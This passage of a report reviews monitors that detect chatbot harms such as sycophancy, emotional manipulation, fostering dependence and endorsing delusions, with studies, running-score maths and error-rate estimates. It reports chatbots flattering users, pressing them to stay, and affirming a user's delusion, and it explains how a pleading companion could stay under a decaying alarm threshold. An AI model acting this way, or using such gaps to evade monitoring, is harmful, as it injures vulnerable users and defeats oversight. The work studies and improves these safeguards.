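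This supports adding up flags over a session, but it does not show that one risky reply leads to another. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves at random in 20% of its replies in half of all conversations, and never in the other half. The overall rate is 10%, but the rate after a flagged reply is 20%, which gives a lift of 2 even though nothing is escalating. Part of the measured lift must come from differences like this between conversations. Like the earlier work on these logs, the study also had no comparison group of unharmed users.

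### Second models that intervene during the session

Other researchers have designed monitors that read both sides of the conversation and step in. Their reported results are impressive, but the tests are small or artificial.

*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) describes a system that checks conversations for *parasocial* relationships, one-sided attachments of the kind people form with fictional characters. After every message from either side, Claude Opus 4.1 read the entire conversation so far and voted five times on whether it showed such a relationship. If enough votes were positive, the system would stop the conversation or rephrase the reply.

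The test consisted of 30 conversations written by Claude, each with 20 messages. In ten, the user formed a parasocial attachment. In another ten, the chatbot was sycophantic but the user formed no such attachment, and the last ten had neither problem.

| Positive votes needed to block | Parasocial conversations blocked | Sycophantic conversations blocked | Ordinary conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
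| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The unanimous rule made no mistakes, and it caught every parasocial conversation within the first three messages. In one case the opening message was enough, because the user told the chatbot, "You're the only source I trust now." Real users rarely express attachment so early, so the speed probably reflects how Claude writes such dialogues more than how soon a monitor could act. The sample is also tiny, so even with no false alarms in 20 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%.

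Rath and colleagues count the blocked sycophantic conversations as errors. For a developer who also wants to catch flattery, flagging them would be correct but the label would be wrong, which matters because dependent users and flattered users need different responses. The method also uses about ten times as many tokens as the chatbot alone, which would be very expensive for a service with millions of users.

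*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes a much simpler system called SHIELD. It gives an ordinary language model (Meta's Llama 4 Scout in the main test) the user's message, the chatbot's reply, and a description of five problems: emotional over-attachment, boundary violations, unethical role-play, manipulation to prolong the chat, and encouragement of social isolation. The model then either lets the exchange pass or writes a warning message.

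The researchers gave 100 artificial prompts to five chatbots and obtained 498 usable exchanges. One researcher, who has experience as a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the replies inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of these, a recall of 59%, and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate replies it processed.

The study's main result is a relative reduction of 50% to 79% in concerning content, depending on the chatbot. This reduction equals the recall, because it counts every reply that SHIELD caught as removed. SHIELD caught 8 of 16 concerning replies by GPT-4.1 (50%) and 11 of 14 by Google's small Gemma 3 1B (79%), so a single reply would change either percentage by six or seven points. The study did not test whether the warnings change what users do.

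Each exchange consisted of one message and one reply, so the test did not cover patterns that build up over several turns. SHIELD caught 59% of the inappropriate replies when its instructions defined the five problems in full, but 30% when they gave only the names.

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called EmoGuard, which advises the chatbot without blocking anything. After every three turns, one component assesses the user's emotional state, another looks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests where to take the conversation. A fourth combines their output into guidance for the chatbot's next replies. A harmful reply can therefore reach the user before the next check, but the chatbot can adjust its later replies without ending the conversation.

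In the test, GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis who talked to popular characters on Character.AI, a platform for role-play chatbots. The simulated patients filled in a clinical questionnaire before and after each conversation. For depression, the researchers counted a rise of at least 5 points on a 27-point scale as clinically significant. EmoGuard reduced the share of conversations with such a rise from 9.4% to zero for a domineering chief executive character and from 4.2% to zero for a character possessed by a demon.

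These improvements are hard to distinguish from chance. In an earlier experiment in the same study, also without EmoGuard, the chief executive character produced a significant rise in 29.2% of conversations, three times the later baseline. Each character had only 24 conversations about depression in that experiment, so a rate of 4.2% would be a single conversation. The questionnaire answers also come from a language model simulating a patient.

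More worryingly, the simulated patients' delusion scores rose in more than 90% of conversations without a monitor. Qiu and colleagues report EmoGuard's effect only on depression scores, so its effect on delusions remains unknown.

### Why general safety filters miss relational harm

Developers already have *guard models*, classifiers trained to detect content such as hate speech, sexual material and instructions for crimes. They appear to be of little use against emotional manipulation. When Ben-Zion and colleagues replaced SHIELD's supervising model with Llama Guard 4, Meta's standard filter, it caught none of the 64 inappropriate replies.

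In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in longer conversations and tried to fix it. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash play 1,300 users who pressured ten companion chatbots to misbehave. On average, the chatbots misbehaved in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn ones. In 84% of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, the first bad reply came after the first turn, so a monitor that checked only the opening exchange would have missed them.

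Claude Sonnet 5 marked the first bad reply in each failed conversation. The researchers made two training examples from it: the conversation up to and including that reply, labelled unsafe, and the same conversation ending one reply earlier, labelled safe. This suits live monitoring because it trains the classifier to detect where a conversation goes wrong. They used 16,846 such examples to retrain an older version of Llama Guard and called the result CompanionGuard.

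On 857 new examples, CompanionGuard's average F1 score across 13 types of harm and a "safe" category was 68 out of 100. The best general guard model scored 37, even when given the same written definitions, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57. The original Llama Guard scored zero on each of four relational harms (disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity). CompanionGuard scored 78 on control and 76 on infidelity, but only 46 on manipulation and 24 on disregard.

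CompanionGuard is better at identifying the kind of harm in a reply than at the simpler task of deciding whether the reply is unsafe at all. Its F1 score on the simpler task was 77, but 62% of the test examples were unsafe, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 76. The published figures imply that it caught about 74% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged about 27% of safe ones. On real Replika excerpts, its F1 score fell to 59, which was still about twice the original Llama Guard's score.

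### How well language models judge real companion chats

AICompanionBench, the source of those Replika excerpts, tests whether a general language model could serve as the monitor. Ren and colleagues collected screenshots that users posted on Reddit, extracted the text, and sorted each excerpt into one of eight types of harm or "no harm". They then asked 20 models to classify the same excerpts. The excerpts average seven messages, and almost half concern sexual behaviour.

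Accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama 3 8B to about 85% for GPT-4o. Larger models generally did better, but letting a model reason before answering did not reliably help. Manipulation was the hardest category. For each of the 20 models, fewer than 80% of the excerpts it labelled as manipulation were labelled correctly.

The models varied even more in how often they flagged harmless excerpts. Mistral Medium 3 wrongly flagged 90% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%, and Qwen3-4B flagged 3%. But a model that rarely flags harmless excerpts can still misclassify many harmful ones. Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy was 53%, which implies that it put only about four in ten harmful excerpts in the right category.

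These false alarm rates are probably too high, because Ren and colleagues kept only excerpts that at least four of six screening models had flagged as unsafe, so every harmless excerpt was a difficult case. The accuracy figures may also be too high, because a single annotator labelled the excerpts and then revised the labels after seeing the majority vote of the same 20 models that the benchmark tests.

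Like CompanionGuard, this scheme has no category for emotional dependence or delusion. A companion that tells a lonely user every evening that it is glad to be all he needs could therefore count as harmless.

### OpenAI and MIT's classifiers for emotional cues

The best-known classifiers that cover dependence come from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 LLM classifiers, each with written instructions. Five of them read a whole conversation and look for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence on the chatbot. If any of these detects a sign, more specific classifiers run. Twelve examine the user's messages for signs such as affectionate language, six examine the chatbot's messages for signs such as pet names, and two examine an exchange between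 them. Running the specific classifiers only when needed saves computation, much as Microsoft's cascade does, and using different classifiers for each side keeps the user's state separate from the chatbot's conduct.

For research, OpenAI ran the classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without any person reading them, and received the results in batches. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. The classifiers' results also correlated with users' survey responses, a check against real people that the other monitors lack.

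Phang and colleagues treat their classifiers' output as descriptive statistics and do not expect high precision on individual conversations. They validated each classifier on only a small set of examples. In one part of the study, a single flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. This makes false alarms more likely in long conversations, where dependence and delusional spirals develop.

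Steven Adler later applied these classifiers to Allan Brooks's log. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, the high rates of agreement and flattery he found came from a sample of 200 messages. OpenAI had published the classifiers two months before Brooks's spiral began, but it described the project as a first step and did not commit to using them in its product.

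### What deployed monitors look for

Anthropic has described, in a post, a small model that scans live Claude.ai conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. A match brings up a banner with sources of help. Including fiction makes sense because some people describe their own situation through a character, but the banner will also appear for novelists writing about these subjects. Anthropic gave no recall or precision for the classifier. For delusions and sycophancy, the same post describes training and testing the chat model, but no live classifier.

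ChatGPT has a router that chooses which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which follows safety guidelines more consistently. The Decoder later reported that the router switches models for individual messages, and that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the trigger more broadly as "sensitive or emotional topics". A declaration of love to the chatbot might therefore trigger the switch, but a request to tighten the second paragraph of a letter to a space agency probably would not, since that message isn't emotional.

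The detectors behind OpenAI's October 2025 estimates cover emotional reliance, psychosis and mania, and the company's guidelines for reviewing conversations also include milder signs such as isolated delusions. But OpenAI has not said that a sign of dependence or delusion triggers an alert during the conversation. Georgetown Law criticized the company for not describing in detail how it identifies problematic exchanges. Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell whether the method would work in real time.

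Companion apps, whose users are most at risk of dependence, have disclosed even less. *Chatbots Need Guardrails to Prevent Delusions and Psychosis* reports that Replika said it has a "layered safety framework" and is evaluating additional moderation systems. Replika did not explain what either would detect.

As of early December 2026, no major developer appears to have described a live monitor built specifically to detect dependence or delusional spirals. One reason may be that the early signs are ambiguous. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatric researcher at Aarhus University, expects distinguishing early delusional content from normal conversation to be extremely difficult, because even clinical experts find it very hard.

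## Adding up weak signals over turns and conversations

A user who tells a chatbot that it understands her better than her friends do may be joking, and a chatbot that calls an idea striking may be right. These innocent explanations become less likely if similar remarks keep coming over the next twenty turns. A monitor can therefore learn more by adding up weak signals, first within a session and then across several, than by judging each message alone.

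### How risk builds during a conversation

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how chatbots' behavior changed during conversations. A language model played users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder, or insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. Each user also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, winning approval for a risky step or becoming close to the chatbot. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

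An LLM judge scored every exchange from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). On average, scores rose as conversations progressed. They rose more steeply for users with mania or psychosis than for the other three groups. They also rose earlier when users wanted to depend on the chatbot or have it glorify an extreme mental state. Simulated users with the same aims but no vulnerability received less concerning replies.

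The judge saw each exchange without the earlier conversation, so the growing length of the transcript cannot have caused the rise. But the simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, so some of the rise may reflect increasing pressure from them. Real users do not usually set out to make a chatbot misbehave.

The researchers sorted the conversations into four typical trajectories:

- *Low risk*: the scores hardly rise.
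- *Gradual escalation*: the scores climb over many exchanges.
- *Early escalation*: the scores jump after the first exchange and stay high.
- *Recovery*: the scores rise and then fall again.

These groups overlap considerably. The four-way division scored only 0.32 on a measure where 1 would mean completely separate groups. The trajectories are still useful for thinking about when to raise an alarm. Adding up signals suits gradual escalation, but in an early escalation it delays a warning that the first bad replies would have justified. In a recovery, an alarm at the first bad reply might interrupt a chatbot that was about to correct itself.

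The study also shows how little a single exchange can establish. Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of exchanges for how concerning the chatbot's reply was. Two doctors' scores for the same exchange had a correlation of only 0.41. The LLM judge agreed with individual doctors slightly better, at 0.49. But when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over a whole conversation, the averages had a correlation of 0.87 with another model's rating of the complete transcript, so many uncertain judgements together came close to a judgement of the whole. However, both judges were Claude models with the same written criteria, so they may have shared some mistakes.

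To test the value of stepping in early, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first reply scoring at least 7 in each conversation with a safer version, then continued both the original and the corrected conversation. Over the next five replies, the corrected version scored an average of 0.41 points lower on the ten-point scale, and this difference did not noticeably fade. Catching the first seriously bad reply therefore has a small but lasting benefit.

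Ten exchanges is also short compared with the cases that worry clinicians. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They recommend checking the results of short tests against much longer conversations, because a trend over ten exchanges may not continue.

### A simple running score

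The following rule is an illustration and does not describe any company's product. Let x(t) be 1 if a monitor flags turn t and 0 if it does not. The running score S(t) keeps 80% of its previous value and adds the new flag:

S(t) = 0.8 S(t−1) + x(t)

The score starts at 0, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds 2. Suppose the monitor flags the first, third and fourth turns:

| Turn | Flag | Calculation | Score |
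|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 1 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 × 1.64 + 1 | 2.31 |

The alarm sounds at the fourth turn. An isolated flag never triggers it, because the score reaches 1 and then decays. Even two flags in a row raise the score only to 1.8.

With a factor of 0.8, a flag loses about half its weight in three turns. If the monitor flags every second turn, the alarm sounds at the fifth turn. If it flags every fourth turn, the score never rises above 1.7, so the alarm never sounds, however long the session lasts. A companion chatbot could therefore plead with a lonely user to stay once every four turns, every evening for months, without setting off the alarm.

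A developer could make the score fade more slowly. With a factor of 0.95, a flag on every fourth turn would eventually push the score above 5. But occasional false flags would also accumulate, so the developer would have to raise the threshold, which would make the alarm slower to respond to a sudden escalation.

Fading is especially dangerous when a user mentions suicide. If the woman who no longer saw the point of things asks for the notice about her dog twenty turns later, her remark will have only about 1% of its original weight. A monitor should therefore keep at least two scores. A serious disclosure should stay in the user-safety score for the whole session, and an explicit statement of suicidal intent should trigger that score immediately. The score for the chatbot's conduct can fade, since a single flattering reply is rarely an emergency.

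### How errors add up

Repetition gives a weak detector several chances. Suppose it catches only 30% of bad turns, and its errors are independent, meaning that missing one turn does not make it more likely to miss the next. The probability that it misses all of five bad turns is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

So it catches at least one of the five bad turns 83% of the time. After ten bad turns, the chance that it has missed all of them falls to about 3%.

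False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, the probability of at least one false flag in a session of 200 replies is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18

A detector that is right about 999 harmless replies in 1,000 would therefore raise a false alarm in 18% of these sessions. In a harmless conversation of about 2,500 replies, the length of the longest one in Moore and colleagues' logs, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 92%.

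The running score reduces this problem because it raises an alarm only after at least three flags close together. The next table compares it with an alarm that sounds at the first flag, using the same detector for both and still assuming independent errors.

| Rule | Alarm within five consecutive bad turns | False alarm in a harmless session of 200 replies |
|---|---|---|
| First flag | 83% | 18% |
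| Running score above 2 | 15% | About 1 in 600,000 |

The running score almost eliminates false alarms, but it usually misses a short run of bad turns. If every turn is bad, it takes about 15 turns on average to trigger an alarm, compared with three or four for a system that triggers one at the first flag. That delay might be acceptable in a delusional spiral that goes on for weeks, but not when a user is in immediate danger.

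Real errors are not independent, which changes both columns. A detector often misses a turn because of a feature shared by the whole conversation, such as the language, an unusual delusion or a chatbot that flatters in a dry professional tone. In the extreme case, it catches every bad turn in 30% of bad conversations and none in the other 70%. It still catches 30% of bad turns overall, but its chance of missing all five turns of a conversation is 70% instead of 17%, and collecting more turns would not lower it.

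False flags also tend to cluster in the same session. A detector that mistakes fiction for real distress, for example, may flag a novelist's session dozens of times. Suppose all of its false flags fall in 0.1% of harmless sessions, where it flags every reply. Raising an alarm at the first flag would then affect only that 0.1%, far fewer than 18%. But the running score would raise an alarm in all of those sessions too, so it would not reduce false alarms. Akpinar and colleagues found that flags do cluster in real conversations, but clustering alone does not show whether the chatbot keeps misbehaving or the detector keeps making the same mistake.

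In the clinical audit, when an LLM judge scored conversations produced by exactly the same model, it rated them 0.9 points less concerning on average than other judges did. Weilnhammer and colleagues avoided such pairings in their main results. In a product, a judge with this bias would be too lenient at every turn, and averaging its scores over 200 turns would not reduce the bias.

Some relevant information also never appears in the messages. Morrin and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists or other doctors, explain that two people can write similar things in very different mental states, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. They suggest asking users after short conversations how certain they feel about their belief and whether they would consider evidence against it, then tracking their sleep and behaviour. Without such measurements, researchers cannot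 tell whether a rising score reflects a worsening state of mind or just a change of subject.

### Feeding a score back to the chatbot

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) introduces DelusionScore, which rates delusion-related language in each user message from 0 to 1, and tests what happens when the chatbot receives the score during the conversation. Like Microsoft's cheapest detector, DelusionScore is an embedding classifier, which calculates a probability from a list of numbers representing the text (384 in this case).

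The researchers trained the score on Reddit posts, half from forums where people describe experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling that the world is unreal, and half from forums on subjects such as cooking, engineering and physics. On posts held back from training, the score flagged 88% of those from the first group, and 94% of the posts it flagged came from that group.

These figures make the score look better than it is because they measure how well it predicts which kind of forum a post came from. When two people labelled 100 posts, their labels matched those based on the forum only 80% of the time. On messages from conversations, the score's categories matched human ratings 76% of the time. Because of its training data, the score may also miss delusions like Allan Brooks's, which concerned mathematics. A message about a new law of physics may resemble posts from a physics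 forum more than posts from a forum about paranoia.

To see how DelusionScore changed over time, the researchers had GPT-5-nano imitate Reddit users, using five posts from each user. The simulated users talked to GPT-5 and to small versions of Llama and Qwen for 34 turns, 17 from each side. The table gives the average change in DelusionScore per turn.

| Chatbot | Users from delusion-related forums | Similar conversations with the score fed back | Comparison users |
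|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.019 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.017 | −0.012 |

One conversation shows why the trend is more informative than any single score. A user imagines running a café and gradually comes to treat it as a real place that is waiting for him. GPT-5 encourages him at every step, at one point agreeing that it sounds like "memory rather than fantasy". His first message scores 0.42 and his last 0.90, but the scores in between jump around. For example, they drop from 0.88 on his thirteenth message to 0.48 on his fourteenth, although he has just said that the café seems to have a fixed location. The rise is much clearer in the averages, which go from 0.47 for his first five messages to 0.78 for his last five.

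Some of the chatbot replies that accompanied rising scores looked harmless. The rise was among the steepest with users who doubted whether the world was real. A chatbot might tell one of these users that "it can be difficult to fully prove what is real". A philosophy student could read the same sentence without harm.

For the intervention, the researchers added the score of the user's latest message to the chatbot's instructions and told it to respond "accordingly", without explaining what the number meant or how to reply. The chatbot received no earlier scores, so the experiment tested live feedback but not an accumulated warning. In the café example, the chatbot now explained that repetition can make an idea feel more certain than it is. The user's score again started at 0.42 but ended at 0.21.

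This is a promising result for a simple change that requires no retraining. But Shimgekar and colleagues did not report a comparison with a fixed warning, such as an instruction to be careful with unusual beliefs. Mentioning a "delusion score" at every turn may have made the chatbot cautious regardless of the score's value. They also did not report how the chatbot responded when given ordinary users' scores, so the experiment does not show whether false alarms would make it needlessly suspicious.

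Another weakness is that the simulated users may have become calmer because a language model tends to go along with whatever the other side says, while a real person with a fixed belief might argue or leave. GPT-5's upward trend was also less robust than the main table suggests. It disappeared (−0.001 per turn) without the statistical matching that made the two groups of Reddit users comparable, although the feedback still produced a decline. The researchers describe the conversations as stress tests and emphasize that a lower score means less delusion-related language and is not evidence that anyone's belief has weakened.

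### Carrying warnings from one conversation to the next

A running score normally disappears when the session ends. Suppose a man writes on Monday that his former manager ruined his life and deserves to suffer. On Wednesday he opens a new conversation and asks how to find out where someone parks. His question looks harmless unless the chatbot has access to Monday's message.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced *safety summaries*, notes about earlier conversations that address this gap. A model trained for safety reasoning writes one when a conversation contains something that may matter later in a high-risk situation. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not intend them as a general memory of the user. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much of the earlier conversation to consider and how long the note should influence replies. The company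 has not published the exact trigger or time limit.

A written note, unlike a number, preserves the reason for concern. From a score of 1.6 alone, the model could not tell whether a question about parking is related to Monday's threat. But a mistake in a note can affect several later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy.

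OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a single conversation. It reports these improvements in safe replies on deliberately difficult tests:

| Type of risk | Within one long conversation | Across several conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

The figures across conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after the change, so the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. If 40% of replies were safe before, a 50% improvement could mean that 60% or 90% were safe afterwards. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes, which suggests the notes do little to worsen normal use.

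The summaries do not cover emotional dependence or delusions. In May, OpenAI named biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, and the next measures it announced, in October, concerned violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will share potentially dangerous information more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that the company may temporarily pause an account after several chats in which the user appears to fixate on violence, which amounts to counting warnings across conversations.

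OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no comparable measure for dependence or delusions among its October and early November announcements. Dependence may need such a measure most, because it can develop through hundreds of short chats that all look harmless. Notes that expire after a limited time are poorly suited to detecting dependence, because a system might have to keep records about a user for months to notice that she has gradually stopped mentioning her friends. Shimgekar and colleagues warn that even a delusion score may count as health-related information, and argue that developers should get users' consent and tell them what the system infers and how it uses the result.

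## How much the monitors miss, and how many false alarms they raise

A detector can classify almost everyone correctly and still raise mostly false alarms, because the people it is meant to find are rare. Missed cases are harder to count, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a count for its chatbot's monitors.

### A worked example

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with 1,000,000 weekly users would have 1,500 such users. A detector with a recall of 0.76 would catch 1,140 of them and miss 360.

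The recall figure comes from the cascade that Akpinar and colleagues built to find risky chatbot behaviour. Detecting suicidal users is a different task, and a detector for it could do better or worse.

The number of false alarms depends on the *false positive rate*, the share of the other 998,500 users whom the detector wrongly flags.

| False positive rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
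|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,140 | 9,985 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,140 | 999 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 1,140 | 100 | 92% |

With recall r, base rate b and false positive rate f, the last column is

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

With a billion weekly users, a detector that clears 99% of harmless users would still wrongly flag about 10 million people a week, and nine out of ten of its alarms would be false. It would also miss 360,000 real cases a week.

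Checking single messages makes the problem worse because real cases are rarer at that level. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 1%, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

A developer can catch more cases by lowering the alarm threshold, but this also flags more harmless users. OpenAI acknowledges that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." Suppose a lower threshold catches half of the 360 missed people but raises the false positive rate from 1% to 2%. There would then be about 55 more false alarms for each additional person caught.

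The base rate is uncertain too, because OpenAI's 0.15% estimate relies on detectors whose error rates the company did not publish. Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.76 flags 0.15% of all users, but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Two thirds of its flags are then false, and the true rate is only about 0.07%. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but it did not mention doing so in its post.

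### Why the misses stay hidden

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because reviewers can read a few hundred flagged conversations and count the real cases. Missed cases are harder to find because they are scattered among everyone the detector did not flag. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, there are 360 missed cases among 988,875 unflagged people, or about one in 2,700.

A reviewer who read the chats of 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would have a 70% chance of finding no missed cases. Finding none would be weak evidence, because the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would mean nearly 3,000 missed people and a recall of 28%.

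When Akpinar and colleagues moved from their own test set to real conversations, they had people check only the flagged replies, so they could estimate precision but not recall. On 6,237 replies from the logs of harmed users, the cascade flagged at least one risky behaviour in 14.9%, the LLM judge in 21.5% and the embedding classifier in 37.8%. The embedding classifier had raised many more false alarms on a smaller sample from the same people, which probably explains part of the gap. But without labels for the unflagged replies, nobody can tell how many real cases the cascade missed.

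Privacy also makes misses hard to measure, because reviewers have to read the private chats of people who have given no cause for concern. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that developers test detectors on synthetic and public conversations instead of routinely reading users' chats. This protects users but leaves the false negative rate in the deployed product unknown. They also warn that a detector's probabilities may not stay accurate on real traffic.

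Even someone who read every chat would miss harm that happens outside the conversation, such as a user withdrawing from her friends. If a user dies, the logs show only that her messages stopped, as they would if she had lost interest in the product.

### Estimating misses with a stratified sample

A developer could get a much better estimate without reading hundreds of thousands of chats. With *stratified sampling*, the developer divides the unflagged users into groups and samples a larger share of users from the groups where missed cases are most likely. Most detectors produce a score that determines whether they raise an alarm, so the developer can group users by that score. Clinicians then label a random sample from each group without seeing the scores.

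If a group has N users and the clinicians find k real cases among the n they review, the estimated number of misses in that group is N·k/n. The figures below are invented, but they add up to the 988,875 unflagged users in the example.

| Detector's score | Unflagged users | Reviewed | Real cases found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
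| Middling | 100,000 | 3,000 | 4 | 133 |
| Low | 878,875 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated misses total 333. With 1,140 cases caught, the estimated recall is 1,140 / 1,473, or 77%, close to the true value of 76%. This estimate took 7,000 reviews.

The bottom row is the weak point because finding no cases among 3,000 users still allows for a rate of about 1 in 1,000. In such a large group, that would mean almost 880 more misses, and the true recall could be as low as 48%. The missed users in this group would also be the ones the detector fails to recognize, such as someone with an unusual delusion that the training examples did not include. To find them, the developer would need to choose some users by signals that do not depend on the detector, such as long sessions in the middle of the night, a complaint to customer support, or a flag from a second detector that works differently.

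Akpinar and colleagues checked their detectors on the Replika chats with a blinded, stratified sample of 100 items, all drawn from flagged replies. No developer appears to have published the same check for unflagged conversations.

An easier check is for a developer to run its monitor over logs from people who have reported psychological harm, like those Moore and colleagues collected, and count how many of these people it would have flagged, and at which turn. The result would not apply to all users, because people who volunteer their logs have usually realized that something went wrong. Those still convinced they have made a discovery have no reason to come forward.

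### Whether experts agree on what counts as a real case

All these calculations assume that a clinician can tell which cases are real. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were desirable and the clinicians guessed at random, they would still agree 50% of the time. On that assumption, their agreement beyond chance was about 0.42 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The clinicians were judging the chatbot's replies, so these figures do not show how well they would agree on whether a user was ill.

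In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 151 simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, with at least three ratings for each conversation. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk 65.7% of the time. They agreed more often on the severity of self-harm (83.9%) and on questions about identifying a risk (84.5% across all four subjects). They agreed on 98.2% of the ratings of the chatbot's clinical judgement, but that figure is less impressive than it looks, because the models scored an average of 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement, which left little room for disagreement.

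*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found much worse agreement when three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies using the same instructions. Reliability was only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they differed on what a good reply should do, such as how directive a chatbot should be.

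In *Chatbots Need Guardrails to Prevent Delusions and Psychosis*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard says he thinks even clinical experts struggle to tell early delusional content from normal messages. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether a pattern in some physics formulas could mean anything. If two psychiatrists reading his third message cannot agree whether it is an early sign of delusion, that message has no reliable label. Without reliable labels, a developer cannot measure what share of early cases its detector catches, however many chats it reviews. Aquilina and colleagues' results are consistent with his view. Their raters agreed much less about whether a message was delusional than about how distressed the user was, even though the researchers had deliberately designed the delusions.

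Detector builders can avoid part of this problem by judging only the chatbot's conduct, as Akpinar and colleagues' detectors do, because the monitor then does not have to diagnose anyone. Clear written criteria also seem to help. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), human raters who were not clinical experts reached substantial agreement on whether replies to users with symptoms of psychosis met criteria developed with clinicians.

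The builders can also cite automated judges that agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found reliability of 0.76 when the researchers added an LLM judge to a group of clinicians, 0.01 lower than among the clinicians alone. In K-Bench, the judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. The K-Bench comparison favours the judge because a consensus reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so a single clinician would also match it more often than she matches a colleague.

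That smoothing supports the builders' case. Suppose each clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them will agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but the majority of three will be right 97% of the time. So clinicians who agree only moderately can still produce good labels together. This stops working when their mistakes are not independent. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* found that the psychiatrists' disagreements were systematic, with some consistently stricter than others, and concluded that adding more raters would not resolve them.

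High recall against expert labels can also mislead. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model flagged 91.5% to 95.2% of the counsellor replies that experts considered harmful, but its agreement with them beyond chance was only 0.33 to 0.39. The 100 test dialogues all came from categories of unsafe behaviour, and a model that labelled every reply harmful would have had 100% recall.

Judging the chatbot's conduct answers Østergaard's objection for behaviour such as claiming to have a childhood, which is false whoever the user is. It works less well for delusional spirals, because a labeller can't tell whether the chatbot endorsed a delusion without deciding whether the user's belief is delusional, and the experts find that hard to do from the early messages. A developer can partly avoid this problem by asking whether the chatbot confirmed a claim without evidence. That question is easier to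 answer, but a monitor that relies on it will also flag a lot of harmless enthusiasm.

### Tests of products that people use

Outsiders cannot sample a company's logs, but they can pose as users and count how often a safeguard responds. These tests measure misses directly because the testers know what they typed.

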